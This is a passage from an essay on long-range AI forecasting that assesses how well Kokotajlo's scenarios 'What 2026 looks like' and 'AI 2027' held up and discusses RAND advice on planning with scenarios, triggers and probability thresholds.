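I'd give this method less weight than he does. Adjusting a scenario's speed changes when its events happen, but it can't correct the scenario where events took another course. In the middle of the scenario's 2026, for instance, China's leadership combines the country's AI research into one national effort, but in August the project saw no sign that this had happened. The grading also covers the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because up to that point it mostly extends straight-line trends. From 2027,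 AI starts speeding up AI research, and the authors thought events could then go up to about five times slower or faster, so the scenario's final year could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Getting 2025 roughly right is weak evidence about how fast that later period would go.

### Why *What 2026 Looks Like* stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, is the best-known success of this kind of forecasting. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He started with a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the scenario quickly.

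Kokotajlo's scenario didn't diverge much from actual technical developments. In the scenario, developers lose interest in making models bigger in 2025 and instead let them run for longer before they answer, and AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026. Collier (2026) went through the results with Kokotajlo in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo said he had looked at the existing technology and asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

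He also got several things wrong. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which mostly didn't happen. He expected companies to develop AI assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He underestimated adoption, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, when the real figure is in the billions.

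One accurate scenario is limited evidence, since we hear about this one because it was accurate. Kokotajlo himself thinks dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy building AI to write anything down.

Where he stopped is as informative as what he got right. In 2021 he said he was posting the years up to 2026 first to get comments, and that he meant to continue until the story reached some kind of end. He later told Patel that he "chickened out". In his draft, the automation of AI research was starting to take off in 2027, and he found this so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter.

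That left a forecast of almost exactly five years, but the length wasn't why he stopped there. In 2025, his team's forecast became much less certain at the same stage of AI development, which was by then less than two years away. He told Collier that AI 2027 looks less far ahead in time but further ahead in technological change. The 2021 scenario had to cover the change from programs that predict text to programs that hold conversations, reason in steps and act as agents. AI 2027 has to cover several more changes of that size, including AI that keeps learning as it works, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion. The number of changes a forecast has to get right is probably a better guide to its difficulty than the number of years it covers.

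### Using a long-range forecast to make plans

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise governments not to base plans on a single date or probability for AGI. They recommend using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. A government prepares for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also advise planners to choose triggers, observable events that would make them reconsider. For example, planners would revise the assumptions behind late dates if AI completed multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

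Different decisions need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI can do, such as whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and tie help for workers to actual changes in employment. Research funding should continue whatever the forecast. They also want forecasts to say how the outcome depends on policy, because a minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular decision would make it 10% or 30%.

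This is sensible advice, but planners still need probabilities, because a budget covers only some of the plausible and serious scenarios and someone has to rank them. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses if transformative AI arrives by 2031. Ignoring any other benefits, it is worth funding if the chance of that is above 10%. The invented mixture gave 39%, or 24% with more weight on the reference class, so the measure is worth funding under either weighting. If it cost $3 billion, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the decision would depend on the weights. A rough probability is often enough, and planners can check whether it is by working out the threshold first.

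Triggers have a similar gap, because they help only if there is time to act after they occur. Suppose a country needs three years to train inspectors for AI companies and starts when AI can complete multiweek projects. If AI transforms the economy one year after that, the inspectors will be ready two years too late. To know whether a trigger comes early enough, planners have to estimate the time between it and the transformation, which is another long-range forecast. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the preparation they describe would have to happen far faster or might come too late.

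Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree in this way about what to do now. Both think the chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough that society needs a workable plan, and making one takes little enough effort to be worthwhile whether the chance is 20% or 50%. Stopping work on the most advanced AI would require a much greater sacrifice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want companies to pause or substantially slow down now, while Erdil thinks it is too early for that.
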